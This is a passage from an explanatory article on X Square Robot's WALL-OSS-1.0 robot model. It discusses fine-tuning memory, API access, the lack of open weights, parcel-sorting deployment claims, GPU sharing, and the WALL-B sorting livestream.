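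At 16 bits per parameter, Lite's weights would take up 8 gigabytes and Nano's 4. Fine-tuning needs far more memory, because the training algorithm usually keeps a gradient and running averages for every parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, Lite would need about 64 gigabytes and Nano 32, not counting the memory for processing images. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so fine-tuning even Nano on one card would require a memory-saving method.

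ITBear notes that X Square hasn't disclosed how much less capable Lite is than the full model, and it reports no test score for Nano. Lite is about the same size as WALL-OSS-0.5, so testing both on the ManipArena tasks would help show how much of the new model's improvement comes from better training and more data rather than from any increase in size.

### Using the API

Instructions for applying and for calling the model are in the documentation for the Quanta X1 Pro, and 爱范儿 gives the address. The Quanta X1 Pro is a wheeled, two-armed research robot that can work from floor level up to 1.6 metres, according to X Square Robot's *Quanta x1 Pro* page. The API presumably supports that robot. ITBear lists no other supported robots and gives no price.

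ITBear doesn't describe the format of a request either. Given what the model needs, an exchange would probably go like this:

1. The robot's computer sends the latest camera images, the joint readings and an instruction such as "pick up the cup". For real-time chunking, it also sends the commands that the robot is still carrying out.
2. The server runs the model and returns the next chunk of movement.
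3. Software on the robot converts the chunk into joint commands, checks that they are safe for this particular arm and carries them out.

Nearly all the data would go from the robot to the server. Three uncompressed images of 448 × 448 pixels take up about 1.8 megabytes, while a second of movement in WALL-OSS-0.5's format (30 frames of 26 numbers) takes up about 3 kilobytes. Two requests a second would need an upload speed of about 29 megabits per second. Compression would reduce that greatly, but heavy compression could blur the edge of a cup's handle.

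Shortly before the release, Li (2026) observed in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* that in the past people often judged a robot model by the tasks it completed in its launch video. Li sees the arrival of APIs as a sign that some models can now transfer to other robot bodies and adapt to a limited range of new tasks. Customers bring their own robots and tasks, so an API is useful only if the model has some of this ability. But a company can open an API before its model works well on most robots, so an API's existence is weak evidence of transfer, and customers' results will be much better evidence.

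### An "OSS" model without open weights

"OSS" usually stands for open-source software, and X Square Robot's earlier releases fit the name. For WALL-OSS-0.5, it published the weights, training code, training recipes and optimizer code. The company also open-sourced WALL-WM within the same few weeks, according to Robotics and Automation News.

When X Square released WALL-OSS-1.0, developers could download XR Harness but not the model. ITBear reported that X Square had announced no definite plan to release the weights or code, and ITBear's longer article two days later still mentioned only the API. Unitree, a competing Chinese robot maker, fully open-sourced its latest foundation model for humanoids in September, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026). Unitree said that this single model could handle 64 tasks on real robots.

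Outsiders can adapt and run the earlier models because their weights are open. LeRobot, an open-source robotics project run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, converted WALL-OSS-0.5 to its own format and compared the result with the original on an RTX 5090 to check that the two matched. Developers can also train the first WALL-OSS further, test it and deploy it directly in LeRobot's software, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*.

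With only an API, researchers can give WALL-OSS-1.0 new tasks on their own robots, which is the most direct way to check X Square's zero-shot claims. But they can't examine the backbone to see how it represents movement, or retrain the model with one part of the method removed. Unless the API also returns text, they can't measure what the second training stage did to the backbone's knowledge of pictures and text. They can fine-tune the model only if X Square offers that as a service, which is awkward for Lite and Nano because cheap fine-tuning is one of their main purposes.

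Repeating an experiment is also harder, because X Square could update the model behind the API. A laboratory that repeated a test six months later might get a different result without knowing why. A fixed, numbered version that stays available would solve this. A factory might have other reasons to want the weights, such as keeping its camera images on site or keeping its robots running when the internet connection fails.

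### What the robots do on the sorting line

WALL-OSS-1.0 is already in use on a parcel-sorting line at a large Chinese logistics company, which ITBear doesn't name. Sorting machines typically scan each parcel's barcode to choose its chute, so parcels have to arrive one at a time, with the barcode where the scanner can read it.

The robots prepare the parcels for this. They work out which way each barcode faces, turn parcels over if necessary, line up the edges and feed the parcels forward one at a time. They also pick out irregular items, which might include torn bags or boxes with unreadable labels.

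Parcel sorting can be difficult for a robot. If a soft bag is lying face down under the corner of a box, the robot has to move the box without knocking it off the belt, find a part of the bag it can grip, turn the bag over and flatten it enough to make the barcode readable. The next parcel may be a rigid box that doesn't need these steps.

ITBear reports that the robots also have to handle parcels again and restart work after an interruption. This is useful in a factory because someone would otherwise have to walk over and clear the line.

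ITBear reports how much data X Square needed, how well the system transferred to another site and how many robots could share a GPU. It gives no sorting speed or success rate for WALL-OSS-1.0 on this line.

### Ten hours of data instead of a thousand

X Square fine-tuned WALL-OSS-1.0 on about ten hours of data from the line, and says a system without pretraining would need more than 1,000. One person could record ten hours in little more than a working day, while 1,000 hours would take about six months. If the figures are right, pretraining makes robots practical for jobs that would not previously have justified the cost of setting them up.

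This is evidence that the model can adapt with little data, not that it has zero-shot ability, because it trained on recordings of the job first. But ten hours of recordings can contain many examples. A skilled worker sorts about 900 parcels an hour, according to 奇偶工作室's *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026), so ten hours at that speed would cover about 9,000. An operator steering a robot at a third of that speed would still produce about 3,000 examples, while X Square used about 500 demonstrations per task to fine-tune WALL-OSS-0.5 in May.

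WALL-OSS-1.0 may already have been trained on parcel sorting before fine-tuning, since package sorting was one of the tasks in WALL-OSS-0.5's pretraining data. If X Square kept those recordings for the new model, some of what it needed for the line came from pretraining on much the same job, and a factory with a less familiar task might need more than ten hours.

ITBear cautions that it is unclear how X Square counted the hours. The total could be raw recording time or only what remained after the quality checks. Ten robots recording for an hour might count as one hour or ten. The total also might not include corrections that people made after the robots started work.

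The comparison also depends on what "without pretraining" means. A network with random weights would have to learn to recognise a parcel as well as move it, so it would need far more data than a VLM that had never trained on movement. Comparing WALL-OSS-1.0 with that VLM would better show what X Square's robot data added. It is also unclear from ITBear's articles whether X Square collected the 1,000 hours or estimated them.

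Both systems would also have to reach the same standard. ITBear writes that ten hours brought the model to a "usable" level, while 中金在线 calls it production level, and neither gives a number. The choice of standard could change the ratio considerably. Suppose the pretrained model reached 90% success after 5 hours and 98% after 100, while the other system needed 500 and 2,000 hours. Pretraining would reduce the data by a factor of 100 at the lower standard but only 20 at the higher one. X Square could resolve this by publishing the success rate and speed of both systems at several points, such as after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours.

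The saving leaves out the cost of pretraining. If X Square used 300,000 hours of recordings, it would have to save 990 hours on each of about 300 lines to make up for them. This comparison is rough because handheld recordings are cheaper than robot ones and the same model can do other jobs. But the economic case for pretraining depends on many customers sharing the model.

### Moving to another site

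ITBear reports that the system kept at least 90% of its original sorting speed and success rate in a test at another site. This is a more demanding test of generalisation than one on the original line, because lighting, camera positions and the mix of parcels can vary between sites.

However, keeping 90% of a high success rate can still mean many more failures. If the robots handled 98% of parcels correctly at the original site, 90% of that would be 88.2%, and the failure rate would rise almost sixfold, from 2% to 11.8%. If speed also fell by 10%, the robots would handle 19% fewer parcels correctly each hour. These are the worst results consistent with the claim, and the actual results may have been much better.

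ITBear doesn't say whether X Square fine-tuned the model again at the new site. If it didn't, the result shows that ten hours of data from one line can be enough for another. The job was still parcel sorting, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other tasks.

### Eighteen robots on one GPU

One Nvidia Blackwell GPU can serve 18 robots running Nano in the configuration that X Square evaluated for production. The robots can share the GPU because, while one carries out a chunk of movement, the GPU can compute chunks for the others.

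If each robot needed two new chunks a second, 18 robots would need 36 predictions a second. A GPU handling them one at a time would have 28 milliseconds for each. At 60 milliseconds, the limit 爱范儿 reports for a prediction, it could serve only eight robots. X Square could reach 18 if Nano were faster, if the robots used longer chunks, or if the GPU processed several requests together. Grouping requests is efficient because the GPU can fetch each weight from memory once for the whole group, but a robot may have to wait for the others' requests to arrive.

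If all 18 robots requested a prediction at once and the predictions ran one after another at 25 milliseconds each, the last robot would get its chunk after 450 milliseconds. During that wait, a belt moving at half a metre per second would carry the parcel about 22 centimetres. To judge how well the sharing works, a customer would therefore need to know the longest delays as well as the number of robots.

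The cost is equally hard to work out, because "Blackwell" covers everything from the RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, to data-centre chips that cost many times as much. Even an expensive GPU is a small part of the cost when 18 robots share it, but all 18 would stop if it failed and there was no spare.

### The August livestream used a different model

X Square's best-known sorting result came from WALL-B, a separate model it developed for home robots. In a livestream on 12 August 2026, a WALL-B system with two arms and ordinary grippers sorted 1,816 parcels in an hour with 98% accuracy. Nobody took over from the robot, according to 梦瑶 (2026), in *国产具身智能创全球新纪录！以30%成本跑赢 Figure AI 45%效率，聪明的具身大脑成关键*.

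The parcels included boxes, soft bags, cylinders and fresh food packed in foam, all in random positions. The robot flipped small parcels quickly but turned heavy ones in stages, and used both arms for large boxes. When one parcel lay on top of another, the robot separated them before sorting. At 98% accuracy, it would have handled about 36 parcels an hour incorrectly.

X Square compared WALL-B's speed with the average of 1,248 parcels an hour that the US company Figure AI had reported in May. WALL-B was about 45% faster, and 梦瑶 reports that its hardware cost 70% less than Figure's humanoids with five-fingered hands. But Figure's three robots had worked in shifts for 200 hours, so their average included far more time for things to go wrong. According to 奇偶工作室, they also handled parcels that were more standardised, which should have made sorting easier.

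X Square soon ran a longer test at a robotics conference in Beijing. X Square Robot (2026) reported that WALL-B sorted 10,000 parcels in 5 hours and 14 minutes, or 1,911 an hour, so it could sustain its earlier speed for more than an hour. The company also said that a WALL-B system was already working on a live parcel line. It didn't name the customer, so it is unclear whether WALL-OSS-1.0 later took over that line or went to a different one.
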